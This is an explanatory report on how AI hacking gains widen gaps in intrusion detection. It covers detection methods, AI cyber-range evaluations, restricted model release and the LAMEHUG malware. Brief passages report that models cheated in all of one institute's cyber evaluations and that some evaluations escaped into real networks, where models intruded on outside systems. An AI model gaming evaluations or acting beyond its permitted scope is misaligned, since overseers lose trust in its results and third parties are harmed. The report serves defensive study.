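# Detection gaps after sudden jumps in AI hacking ability, and whether early telemetry can close them

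## How attacks are detected, and how a detection gap opens

Intrusion detection means noticing break-ins from the records that computers produce as they run. These records, or telemetry, include logins, processes started, network connections and requests to AI models. Larger organisations usually collect them in one place, where software raises alerts for a team called a security operations centre to review. Most of that software relies on descriptions of earlier attacks. Someone studies a break-in, writes down the signs that revealed it and shares them so that others can catch the next one.

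Detecting attacks from descriptions of earlier ones works while attackers change their methods more slowly than the descriptions spread. A capability jump is a rise in what attackers can do with AI that outpaces defenders' usual cycle for updating detections. It opens a detection gap, which is the time between the first attack that uses a new ability and the day defenders have a working detection for it. An early signal can shorten the gap only if defenders can turn it into a working detection in time.

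### One intrusion, from entry to theft

In March 2023 the ransomware group Black Basta broke into Capita, a British outsourcing company. Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, later fined Capita £14 million and published a timeline in *Capita fined £14m for data breach affecting over 6m people* (2025). The right-hand column below lists the telemetry that steps like those in the timeline ordinarily leave at any organisation.

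| When | What happened | Usual telemetry |
|---|---|---|
| 22 March | An employee's computer downloaded a malicious file | A web request, a new file on disk, a new process |
| After entry | The attacker installed malicious software and stayed in the network | Unfamiliar processes, repeated connections to an outside address |
| Before the theft | The attacker gained administrator permissions and reached other areas | Reads of stored credentials, logins to machines an account rarely uses |
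| 29–30 March | Nearly one terabyte of data left the network | Connection records with very large outbound volumes |
| 31 March | The attacker deployed ransomware and reset all user passwords | Mass changes to files, a burst of password resets |

The file was JavaScript, and the legal blog Alston Privacy reports that it probably arrived through a drive-by download, in which visiting a web page is enough to download the file. No single log records a whole attack. Shoaib, Suh and colleagues (2026) explain in *Set an Exploit to Catch an Exploit* that programs on each computer record processes and files, network monitors record connections, and web servers write each request to an access log.

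Capita's detection system raised a high-priority alert within 10 minutes of the breach. Capita then took 58 hours to quarantine the computer, although its target was one hour, according to ITPro's *Capita fined £14 million after it 'failed to ensure the security'*. By then the attacker no longer needed that computer, and the theft began about five days later.

### Four kinds of detection

A signature is a fixed pattern, such as a file hash or a string of bytes, that identifies a known attack or tool. Many analysts write signatures in a language called YARA. *Mining the YARA Ecosystem* (Dectot–Le Monnier de Gouville, Hamdaqa and Chouchen, 2026) gives an example signature for an invented "Time-Wasting Virus". It matches any file that contains the words "Just one more coffee" or either of two other strings. To write a signature for real malware, an analyst needs a sample of it. The signature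 will then detect later samples only if they contain the same strings, and malware that changes its own code may not.

An indicator of compromise is a concrete trace of a known attack, such as an internet address or a file name, that others can search for. After a break-in in November 2021 at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications (NCSA) in Illinois, analysts extracted the attacker's addresses from the logs. Any other organisation could have searched its own connection records for them. This helps only if somebody has already suffered the attack and noticed it, and the attacker is still using the same address. Attackers often change addresses. *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, a study by Yang, Chen and colleagues of four years of alerts at NCSA, found that about 75% of the addresses behind blocked attack attempts were active on only one day.

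Behavioural rules match what an attacker does, whatever tool the attacker uses. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (Dhananjeyan and Kumaran, 2026) reproduces one written in Sigma, an open format for such rules. The rule raises an alert when a program opens the memory of lsass.exe, the Windows process that holds users' credentials, with any of 24 listed kinds of access. A new credential stealer triggers it as readily as an old one. But the rule's author had to know the technique, the trace it leaves in one log, and the harmless programs that leave the same trace. The rule exempts Task Manager and the antivirus product Malwarebytes, among others.

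Such exemptions accumulate. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran found that, over nine years, maintainers of the main public Sigma collection added exclusions 1,642 times and removed them 304 times. They estimate that 86.7% of exclusions remain in force after three years. Rules therefore tend to narrow with age, and analysts' workload is a reason. *Ruling the Unruly* (2025), a study of network detection rules at a security operations centre, found that rules matching a generalised characteristic significantly increase that workload, and it describes this as a trade-off between specificity and coverage.

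It is hard to establish how much attacker behaviour the rules cover. The usual yardstick is ATT&CK, a catalogue of attacker techniques that the American non-profit MITRE maintains. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran find rules for 329 techniques, 84 of which have only one rule. *From Threat Intelligence to Detection* (2026) cites an earlier count in which rules covered only 60 of 193. The two counts evidently use different units, and the higher one relies on labels that rule authors assign and nobody checks. Either way, a technique can be in the catalogue for years and still have few rules or none.

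Anomaly detection flags activity that departs from a system's normal pattern, without needing a description of the attack. In the NCSA break-in, the compromised server set off 1,100 alerts in a four-hour window, compared with 0.14 for an average computer there. A detector watching this count would have flagged the server without any knowledge of how the attacker got in. Such a detector needs an accurate baseline of normal activity in advance. Axelsson, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), warned that a patient attacker can train such a system to treat illegitimate activity as normal. Axelsson uses the term "signature detection" more broadly than this report does, to cover every method that defines undesirable activity in advance, including behavioural rules.

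### The gap as a formula

Suppose a signal arrives L days before the first attack it warns of. L is the lead time. Suppose also that analysing the signal, then writing, testing and deploying a detection, takes D days. The gap in days is

G = D − L,

and it closes (G = 0) when L is at least D. With L = 11 and D = 14, attackers have three days in which nothing catches them. With no warning at all they have 14. And if the first signal is an attack that somebody discovers 20 days after the attacks began, L is −20 and the gap is 34 days.

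Negative values of that size and larger occur. Leyla Bilge and Tudor Dumitraş found 18 flaws in telemetry from 11 million computers that attackers had exploited before disclosure, for an average of 312 days. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy (2026) describe that result in *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?*, where they also try to date such events.

A running detection still catches only a share of attacks, call it c. If attackers strike r times a day for T days, the number they get away with is

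r × [G + (1 − c) × (T − G)].

If a defender faces one attack a day for 30 days, with a three-day gap followed by a detection that catches two-thirds of attacks, it misses 3 attacks during the gap and 9 after it closes. The two-thirds share, c, is invented but plausible, since network alerts could not detect 4 of the 11 successful attacks that Yang and colleagues matched to NCSA's alert records. The centre also had alerts from the computers themselves, which the researchers could not see. Closing the gap a few days sooner with a poor detection may be worth less than it appears.

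Neither D nor L is easy to measure. For D, Shoaib and colleagues searched three collections of published detection rules for ones that detect exploitation of 45 publicly catalogued software flaws. Only 37 of the flaws had a rule. For 33 of the flaws, working exploit code was public before the first rule, by a median of 22 days. That is a fair first estimate of how long it takes to write a rule when the attack is already public, but it leaves out the time each organisation needs to install the rule, and nobody knows when the rule writers started.

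Delays for public malware signatures vary far more. Dectot–Le Monnier de Gouville and colleagues measured the time from a malware family's disclosure to its first public YARA rule: 2 days for Sunburst, the backdoor in a much-publicised supply-chain attack, 79 for the BlackCat ransomware, 1,236 for Emotet and 4,589 for QakBot. These figures come from public GitHub repositories, which leave out commercial vendors' private rules, so the QakBot figure does not mean that it went undetected for twelve years. The spread suggests that volunteers write rules quickly for attacks that make news and slowly for the less-publicised tools used to prepare them.

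D can also shrink. Analysts write rules by hand, but Shoaib and colleagues built a tool, Encore, that derives them from published exploit code without running it. Its rules found exploitation of 43 of the 45 flaws in recorded logs. For only 12 of those flaws, the rules matched evidence of the exploit itself. For the rest, they flagged requests to the vulnerable part of a website, which gives an analyst a lead to follow up. Encore needs published exploit code, so it can't derive rules from an exploit that an attacker has an AI model write and keeps private.

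L is harder to measure, because the date of the first attack is usually unknown. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy gathered dated evidence of exploitation for 3,756 flaws. For 2,401 of them, the earliest date was the day a catalogue listed the flaw as exploited, and only 875 dates came from a first-hand observation in such a catalogue. Catalogues also add flaws in bulk. The American government's catalogue listed 287 on its first day, in November 2021. The recorded first attack is often later than the real one, which makes the calculated lead time too long. Some warnings that look early will therefore have arrived after the attacks began.

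### Three ways a capability jump widens the gap

AI may give attackers techniques that no rule describes. Analysts then have to start from nothing, which lengthens D, and existing detections catch a much smaller share of attacks in the meantime. In the late 1990s DARPA, the US military's research agency, had several signature-based detectors tested on a simulated network. Axelsson notes that their detection rates fell sharply on previously unknown attacks.

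A jump may instead let attackers run known techniques faster than people respond. The formula gives G = 0 here, because a detection is running, and the defender loses anyway. The NCSA break-in went like this, as Yang and colleagues reconstructed it:

- At 03:42 the attacker reached a database server on which one username had no password.
- At 03:44 the attacker downloaded three files to it and the server began scanning outside computers, which set off the first alert.
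- At 07:11 an analyst recognised the attack and cut the server off.

That delay is almost three and a half hours, at a centre that operates around the clock. In the centre's records, discoveries peak between 8 and 10 in the morning, while more attacks begin outside working hours. A delay of that length matters little if the attacker needs two days for the next step, but an attacker who needs ten minutes may finish before anyone reads the alert. Automatic blocking can address this problem, but a new rule can't. NCSA's system handled 44.9% of alerts without human involvement, mostly cases the centre considered simple enough to automate.

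The third effect is volume, as attackers use known techniques at ordinary speed against far more targets. It becomes worthwhile to have an AI agent spend an hour attacking organisations that never justified a week of a skilled attacker's time, and many of them have nobody watching. Those that do have analysts get longer queues of alerts. NCSA's team of nine faced about 134,700 alerts a day from 2018 to 2020, with an exceptional peak in early 2018 when a new variant of the Mirai botnet, a network of hijacked devices, scanned the centre's addresses. The later average was about 25,000. Volume also reduces lead time. The first victim's warning helps other organisations only if they have time to act on it, and they have none if the attacker can strike a thousand of them on the same afternoon.

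Each of these cases leaves different evidence. A missing rule produces no alert, a slow response leaves an alert that nobody acted on in time, and too much volume creates a backlog.

### Why false alarms set the limit

Axelsson's paper is the classic explanation of why alerting on anything suspicious fails against unknown attacks. Harmless events so outnumber malicious ones that even a low false-alarm rate can produce mostly false alarms. If a detector sees a million events a day, ten of them malicious, and it catches 99% of the malicious events and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones, it will catch 9.9 of the ten on average and raise about 1,000 false alarms. Fewer than one in a hundred alarms will be real.

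In general, if I stands for an intrusion and A for an alarm, Bayes' theorem gives the chance that an alarm is real:

P(I|A) = P(I)·P(A|I) / [P(I)·P(A|I) + P(not I)·P(A|not I)].

Because so few log records come from intrusions, the share of alarms that are real depends mostly on the false alarm rate, and improving the detection rate hardly matters. Axelsson imagined a small site with a million log records and two intrusions a day, each touching ten records. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, about 2% of its alarms would be real. The anomaly detectors for which Axelsson could find test results had false alarm rates at least ten times the required 1 in 100,000. The best signature-based detectors came close to the required rate.

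The site was hypothetical, but later measurements have been no more encouraging. Of the 14.4 million alerts that NCSA's network monitor raised between December 2020 and July 2022, Yang and colleagues tied 1,114, or 0.01%, to successful attacks, and 1,101 of those came from the database break-in. Most of the rest were not errors in the ordinary sense, since about 49% correctly matched something that had a legitimate explanation and 27% were real attempts that failed. NCSA runs an unusually open research network, so a bank's proportions would differ. Still, two decades after Axelsson, *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey of work on sorting alerts with AI, calls the same constraint a primary driver of alert fatigue.

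People also get worse at spotting attacks when real ones are rare. Axelsson had no computer security experiments on this and drew on studies of power stations and paper mills instead. Later work has supplied some of the missing evidence. *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) describes a test by Dutt and colleagues in which participants trained on alarms that were 52% genuine later caught more attacks, with fewer false alarms, than participants trained on alarms that were 12% genuine. The proportion of genuine alarms that real analysts see is far lower than in either group's training.

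In *Outside the Closed World* (2010), Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson tried to explain why hardly anyone ran anomaly detectors on real networks, even though researchers kept publishing ones with excellent laboratory scores. They argued that machine learning is good at recognising things similar to its training examples, as a spam filter does, whereas anomaly detection requires it to recognise things it has not seen before. Ordinary network traffic is also far more varied than outsiders expect, so harmless anomalies are common. Errors do more harm than they do in, say, product recommendation, because each false alarm takes up an analyst's time and a missed attack can mean a breach. They also described a "semantic gap", meaning that an analyst who learns that some activity is unusual still doesn't know whether it is an attack or what to do about it. The public test data were old and partly simulated,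 which inflated the detectors' scores. Axelsson had already suspected a similar problem with the DARPA test, where the attacks varied between training and testing but, as far as he could tell, the background traffic did not.

The main change since then is that defenders now combine weak alarms. In *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?*, Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues (2026) give the example of a crashing PDF reader, a new user account and heavy outbound traffic. Each means little alone, but all three on one computer within a day suggest an infection followed by data theft. The researchers scored each alert by its severity and regularity, and by the number, variety and rarity of nearby alerts. On eight datasets, a randomly chosen true alert outranked a randomly chosen false one 92% of the time on average, compared with 72% when they ranked alerts by severity alone.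 Roelofs and colleagues (2024) report that their model, which also combines alerts, found all 592 attacks at a company with over 50,000 employees, with 2 false positives.

These results weaken the pessimistic reading of Axelsson, at least for intrusions that unfold over several steps, but they are less reassuring about a capability jump. The 92% figure does not depend on how rare true alerts are, so it cannot alone show how many false alerts an analyst must read before reaching a true one. Seven of the eight datasets came from testbeds or simulated attack plans, so part of Sommer and Paxson's complaint still applies. More seriously, both methods start from alerts that other detections have already raised, so they have nothing to combine if a new technique triggers none. They can help after a capability jump only if an attacker using a new technique still takes several familiar steps that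 trigger alerts on the way to the data.

### When early signals arrive

Some signals exist before any attack. A test may reveal that an AI model can carry out a kind of attack no model managed before, or a researcher may privately tell a software maker about a flaw. Private knowledge can be enough to bring L up to D. *Security* (2018) compared 176 catalogued flaws with signatures for Snort, a widely used network intrusion detector, and found many signatures that predated the flaw's public disclosure, usually by a day and in some cases by more than a month. This evidence is only suggestive, because disclosure and first attack are different events. A model test result can come months ahead of an attack, but it is harder to use because it seldom contains a string or log entry from which to write a detection.

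Other signals come while an attacker prepares. About a month before the NCSA break-in, the same attacker scanned at least 175 of the centre's computers, including the server they later broke into, on five different days. The scans raised five alerts. If someone had recognised them at the time, L would have been about 30 days, twice the D of the earlier example. But L is counted from when somebody recognises a signal, and it was zero here because nobody picked those five alerts out of the tens of thousands that arrived each day. Yang and colleagues found them afterwards by searching a year of connection logs for an address they already knew.

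The remaining signals are a victim's indicators, a new entry in a catalogue of exploited flaws, and a sample of malware. They appear only after a first attack elsewhere. They are the most specific signals because they describe an actual attack, but they come too late for the first victim. How much they help everyone else depends on how long the attacker takes to move on to other targets. The first public YARA rule for the WannaCry ransomware appeared on the day of its disclosure in May 2017, which is the shortest D possible. By then WannaCry was already spreading from computer to computer around the world.

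## Claude Mythos and the 2026 rise in measured hacking ability

On 7 April 2026, the American AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which led to the best-known warning from a test of an AI model. Anthropic thought the model's hacking ability too dangerous for general release and gave it only to selected organisations that defend or maintain important software. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published with the model, describes "a striking leap" in its test scores. Others soon disputed that there had been a leap. The dispute matters because defenders can prepare now for next year's attacks if hacking ability rises predictably, even if steeply, but after a jump they have only the time between the test and the first attack.

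### What evaluators tested and found

Most tests of hacking ability are capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model must break into a deliberately flawed program or website and retrieve a hidden piece of text, the flag. Cybench, a widely used set, has 40 exercises from four competitions. *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks*, by the security testing company Irregular, reports that Cybench scores rose from 10% in early 2024 to 82% in November 2025. Most models were still below 25% at the end of 2024. Mythos Preview then completed every task, so Cybench can no longer measure whether later models are better.

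Cybench's tasks are public, so their solutions may have been in the models' training data. For this reason, Irregular also tests models on private tasks. The leading models scored near zero on the hardest of these until mid-2025 and roughly 60% by late autumn. Irregular attributes the rise to better reasoning, better training data and improvements in the harness, the software that gives a model tools, memory and instructions.

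Each of these exercises tests a narrow skill, but an intrusion like the one at Capita takes many skills in sequence. To measure that ability, evaluators build simulated networks called cyber ranges and have an AI agent attack them. An agent is a model that carries out a task in many steps, using tools and reacting to the results. The best-known range from the AI Security Institute, a British government body, is called The Last Ones and imitates a company network with about 20 computers in four subnetworks. The agent starts with a foothold inside the network and has to steal data from a protected database. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the route as 32 steps grouped into nine milestones, including credential theft, moves from machine to machine and reverse engineering.

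The institute estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. An agent gets up to 100 million tokens, the word fragments in which models read and write. A run of that length cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, according to the AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

Before Mythos Preview, no model had finished The Last Ones. The table gives the institute's results from Mythos Preview onward. Cooling Tower is a second range, built around the systems that run industrial equipment, and Zero Energy is a later, harder range.

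| Published | Model | Range | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | The Last Ones | 16 of 32 steps on average, no complete run |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, early version | The Last Ones | 22 steps on average, 3 of 10 runs complete |
| April 2026 | OpenAI's GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 2 of 10 runs complete, 3 of 10 in a later post |
| May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 runs complete |
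| May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 runs complete |
| December 2026 | OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | No complete run |
| December 2026 | OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 |
| December 2026 | OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) explains that some early tests used an internal version of Mythos Preview that was weaker than the one Anthropic gave its partners on 7 April. The institute's April results therefore understated the capabilities of the version those partners had.

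Zero Energy has stronger security controls than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted route to a compromise. The institute published the results on 1 December in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). It had expected Zero Energy to hold "for a lot longer", according to *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (Shanklin, 2026). GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run is missing because of an infrastructure fault, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing.

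These results should be discounted somewhat. The institute switched off the models' safeguards, so a member of the public would not get the same help from the version on sale. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that an error in the setup gave the model a head start. In July the AI Security Institute had also reported that models cheated in all its cyber capability evaluations. That makes small differences between scores less trustworthy, but the change here was large, from no complete runs to 23 out of 23.

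### The dispute over suddenness

In testimony to the US Congress in June 2026, published as *The AI Security Landscape* (2026), Chris Meserole argued that the new models "follow a longstanding trendline". Meserole directs the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. His main example is SWE-bench Verified, a test of software engineering. In early 2025, researchers forecast that the best score would rise from about 60% to 87% within a year. The leading models of early 2026 scored around 80%, and Mythos Preview reached 93%. Meserole also lists previously unknown flaws that AI systems had found by themselves, starting with one in the database SQLite in 2024. A team at Berkeley found 15 in the spring of 2025, and Google's Big Sleep found about 20 that summer.

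The software scores are weak evidence about hacking, and their percentage scale can make large improvements look small. A rise from 80% to 93% means that failures fell from 20% to 7%, or by almost two-thirds. Because the test stops at 100%, no model can score far above the trend.

In late 2025, Irregular cited its private tasks as evidence of "a capability shift". This was some months before Mythos, so that shift and Anthropic's leap are separate events, and Meserole's trend line has to fit both.

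The institute's own trend estimates kept changing. It measures the length of task, in human expert time, that a model completes 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 that was 16 minutes. If the length doubles every d months, then after t months it has grown by a factor of

2^(t/d).

In November 2025 the institute estimated the doubling time d at 8 months, which means nearly threefold growth in a year. In February 2026 its internal estimate was 4.7 months, or nearly sixfold growth in a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends, and the institute could not tell whether they were an isolated break or the start of a faster trend. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, which the institute published in May, gives this history. The test also had few tasks hard enough to measure further gains. Only six took a human eight hours or more, and the two models solved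 nearly all of them.

Epoch AI, a research group, combined about fifteen hacking tests into one index. The version of Mythos Preview that partners received was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. A defender planning by that trend would have expected Mythos's level of ability in about November 2026. GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead. Most of Mythos's unexpected gain was in writing exploits, the code that takes advantage of a flaw. Epoch AI was much less sure that Mythos Preview was better at finding flaws, since earlier models were already good at it and Anthropic's partners were suddenly spending far more on the search.

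### Why a steady rise can look like a jump

Smooth progress on single skills can produce sudden progress on whole attacks. Suppose an attack has n steps and a model succeeds at each with probability p, regardless of how the others went. The chance of completing the attack is

pⁿ.

With 32 steps, as in The Last Ones, this gives:

| Success at each step | Success at the whole attack |
|---|---|
| 90% | 3% |
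| 95% | 19% |
| 98% | 52% |
| 99% | 72% |

Between the first and third rows, scores on a test of single skills would rise by eight points, too little to call a jump, while completed attacks would become fifteen times as common. Meserole's account of the skills and the institute's and Anthropic's account of the attacks can therefore both be right.

By the same formula, finishing 3 runs in 10 corresponds to 96.3% success per step, and 6 in 10 to 98.4%. The later version of Mythos Preview might therefore have been only two percentage points more likely to succeed at each step. Chance might also have contributed, since a result of 3 in 10 is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 7% to 65%.

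The assumption that steps are independent does not fit the institute's figures well. If every step were equally hard and a run ended at the first failure, a model that finishes 30% of its runs would complete 18 steps on average, but Mythos Preview averaged 22. A model that averages 16 steps, as Claude Opus 4.6 did, should finish about one run in five, but it finished none. The most likely explanation is that a few hard steps late in the attack stop most runs. That makes progress more abrupt than the formula suggests, because a model that lacks one necessary skill finishes no runs, however good it is at everything else, but may finish most of them once it has that skill.

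But an agent that fails at a step can often try again or look for another route, so it is more likely to get through each step if it can keep going longer. Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the limit of 100 million tokens, according to the AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. An attacker who can pay for more tokens than the institute allowed could get further with the same model.

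The clearest example comes from two OpenAI models that both the institute and Irregular tested. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded on Zero Energy, while GPT-6 Astra always did. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares the same models on other tests. On CyScenarioBench, which also requires a complete attack, the success rate rose from 27% to 59%. On FrontierCyber, where models look for unknown flaws in real software and hardware, it rose from 14% to 63% on easy challenges, 15% to 30% on medium ones and 17% to 39% on hard ones. Neither model solved a challenge in the top "elite" class. The same improvement therefore roughly doubled the success rate on some tests and raised it from zero to 100% on another, so whether a test shows a jump depends partly on how hard it is for the models being compared.

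A score of zero on a long attack is therefore poor evidence of safety. The average number of steps completed is a better early signal, since it was already rising before any model finished. Irregular's article described long chains of steps as an effective barrier to AI attackers in late 2025, but similarly cautioned against assuming that the barrier would last, and Mythos Preview completed such a chain less than six months later.

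### Tests with nobody watching

These results provide almost no evidence about whether attacks would set off alarms, which is their main weakness for studying detection. The Last Ones and Cooling Tower had no defenders or defensive software, and agents faced no penalty for actions that would trigger an alert. In April the institute said it would build ranges with active monitoring and real-time response. Zero Energy, which came later, had better security controls but still no security team watching.

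Long attacks could help defenders here because each step is another chance to catch the attacker. If each of 32 steps has a 10% chance of raising an alarm that somebody acts on, the attacker has only a 3% chance of getting through unnoticed. If each step has a 2% chance, the attacker's chance rises to 52%. The rate at which an AI agent's steps raise such alarms is therefore crucial, but hardly anybody has published one.

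The AI Security Institute has tried models in one defended setting, its own cloud environment. Over two weeks in 2026, its staff had several models search a staging copy of its research platform for misconfigurations. The search found several real ones, including one that let attackers impersonate other users. The exercise can't show how often defenders would detect a full attack, because it was designed to find weaknesses and because searching for misconfigurations may leave fewer traces than stealing credentials or copying out a database.

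In the summer of 2026, some security evaluations accidentally reached real networks, and models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta got into systems there, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed credentials (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). In one case, an OpenAI evaluation led to an intrusion at the AI company Hugging Face.

The fastest Zero Energy run took 5 hours 18 minutes, so it would have finished long before Capita quarantined the infected computer. The analyst who ended the NCSA break-in after three and a half hours might have stopped such an attack partway through, if there had been an alert.

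### What restricted release bought

Anthropic responded to its own test results with Project Glasswing, which gave a limited group of defenders and providers of critical software access to Mythos Preview, with up to $100 million in credits for using it. OpenAI runs a comparable programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, for trusted security practitioners. Both are attempts to lengthen L, the lead time, by giving defenders the ability before attackers get it. The lead ends when attackers can use a comparable model from any source, so no company controls its length alone.

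Glasswing's head start for defenders lasted 23 days by one measure. On 30 April the institute published its evaluation of GPT-5.5, and the programmer Simon Willison (2026) pointed out that this model was comparable to Mythos and already generally available. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) concluded that the promised head start was disappearing faster than expected. Twenty-three days is almost exactly the median delay that Shoaib and colleagues found between public exploit code and the first detection rule, so defenders had about enough time to write one round of rules.

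Twenty-three days is probably too pessimistic. The comparison used the early version of Mythos Preview and tests on which both models scored close to the maximum. Epoch AI puts the version that Glasswing partners used well ahead of GPT-5.5 at writing exploits. An attacker using a commercial model also has to get past its safeguards and leaves records with the provider. Anthropic also added new safeguards to Claude Fable 5, which it announced in June and which shares its underlying model with the new Mythos 5.

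Open-weight models remove both obstacles, because anyone can run one out of its developer's sight and strip out its safeguards. In July 2026 the institute found that the best open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind closed ones, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. The leader, GLM-5.2, matched Claude Opus 4.6 on short tasks. On The Last Ones it kept pace with that model as far as step 11 and then stalled. A full run cost an estimated $46, compared with $1.19 for the weaker DeepSeek V4-Pro. If the same lag applied to Mythos Preview, an open-weight equivalent would appear between August and November 2026. The institute warned against that extrapolation, because open-weight developers might take longer to reproduce a sudden jump than they had taken to follow a trend.

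Later that month the AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, assessed Kimi K3, a Chinese model whose weights were due for release at the end of July. They found it trailed the leading closed American models in hacking ability, but a lag of 4 to 7 months leaves defenders little time. Nobody can withdraw a model once its weights are public.

Defenders used the head start mainly to find and fix flaws. Epoch AI counted the serious flaws recorded in the public CVE catalogue for 21 notable organisations and found 142% more than the 2025 level in April and 262% more in May. Palo Alto Networks, a security company in Project Glasswing, said that frontier models had done a year's worth of penetration testing in under three weeks. Results were poorer in code that had already been heavily audited. In curl, a program for transferring data, Mythos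 Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Some of the surge in recorded flaws must also reflect spending, since earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget.

Defenders don't need to detect attacks on a flaw on computers whose owners have installed the fix. Glasswing's effect on detection is much less clear. Meserole expects AI agents to write detection rules quickly for new flaws and techniques, which would shorten D. Yet researchers have measured how fast AI attackers are improving far more thoroughly than how fast AI can help close the detection gap. Only one of the fifteen or so tests in Epoch AI's index, Microsoft's CTI-REALM, measures defence. In it, models turn reports about threats into working detection rules.

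### Forecasts and the attacks that followed

In April 2026, Unit 42, the threat intelligence team at Palo Alto Networks, estimated that attackers would have Mythos's abilities within a year. By its own count, the first waves had arrived five months later. In *Unit 42 warns AI has shifted balance of power*, Kapko (2026) reports a case that Sam Rubin, a senior vice president there, described at a press briefing on 26 August. An attacker used an AI agent framework against one of Unit 42's customers and exploited 50 applications, along with other weaknesses, in less than 10 hours. Rubin estimated that this would have taken at least 10 days before AI. By that estimate, the attack was at least 24 times as fast as people working around the clock, or 8 times as fast as people working eight-hour days.

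The forecast of trouble within the year was right, and if anything too relaxed. But it gave customers at most four and a half months before this attack, and "within a year" is too vague to schedule work by. It also described an ability rather than a specific attack, so nobody could have written a detection rule from it. The case doesn't fully confirm the forecast, either. Kapko names no model and does not say that the attacker found new flaws, which was the ability that had alarmed Anthropic's partners. An attacker with a less capable model and a list of known flaws might have done the same. Unit 42 also belongs to a company that sells protection against such attacks.

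In June the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, also warned that AI would transform both attack and defence. "The timeline is not years, it is months," it said (Martin, 2026, *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). The evidence did not support this at first. In late September software makers were issuing fixes at record rates, but observers had seen no comparable rise in attacks. On 3 November officials at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre still said that experts had not observed a matching rise in exploitation.

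Three weeks later the same agency reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks, which it said began in September. According to *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), organisations in several sectors had reported attackers using agent frameworks built for authorised security testing. The attackers ran them on cheap open models or through access bought from illegal resellers.

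If the rise began in September, the June warning came about three months before it, which would be enough time to write and install many detections. Attackers had already used AI in real intrusions in 2025, before the warning. The agency announced the rise at least seven weeks after it began, so a defender who waited for official confirmation before acting would have had a negative L, despite the public warning from five governments.

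The National Cyber Security Centre also stressed that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel". Earlier that month its chief executive, Richard Horne, had blamed long-tolerated flaws that attackers could now find and exploit at enormous scale. The attacks of autumn 2026 were therefore mostly a problem of speed and volume. The agency's tone changed on 1 December, when the institute published its Zero Energy results and the agency published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). The models behind that step change had found routes through a network that nobody had planted. The frameworks and cheap open models that attackers were using that autumn were much less capable.

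## Malware that rewrites itself, and what signatures still catch

AI can weaken signatures without making attackers more skilled, because a model that writes ordinary code can also rewrite a malicious program so that each copy looks different to a scanner. Since 2025, researchers have found several malicious programs that query a language model while they run. These have given defenders less trouble than their descriptions suggest, because most are crude and because a program that depends on a language model carries fixed traces that older malware lacked.

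### LAMEHUG and PROMPTFLUX

On 10 July 2025, Ukraine's computer emergency response team, CERT-UA, received reports of suspicious emails that came from compromised accounts and impersonated ministry officials, according to The Hacker News (2025). According to Security Affairs' *LameHug*, the attached archive was disguised as a ministry document. The archive contained a Python program that CERT-UA calls LAMEHUG and links, with moderate confidence, to the Russian hacking group APT28.

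Google Threat Intelligence Group tracks the same program as PROMPTSTEAL, and its *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) explains how it worked. While the victim saw what looked like an image generator, the program sent fixed requests to Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model that Hugging Face hosts. The model replied with one-line Windows commands to list details of the computer and its network and to copy office documents into one folder. The program ran these commands without checking them and sent the results to the attackers' server.

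Any programmer could have written those commands into the file, so the model added little. But leaving them out meant that a scanner had no suspicious commands to find before the program ran. It also made the attackers dependent on a company that could cut off their access to the model. Google thinks they used stolen access tokens to reach it. Google had not previously seen malware query a language model in a live operation. Later samples showed that the attackers were still developing the program.

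CERT-UA found LAMEHUG through reports about emails, not through unusual model activity. Google says it identified the program in June. MITRE ATT&CK's catalogue entry, *LAMEHUG* (2026), dates from 21 April 2026, more than nine months after CERT-UA's discovery. The delay probably did little harm, because the techniques the entry describes, such as listing a network's accounts, were already in the catalogue.

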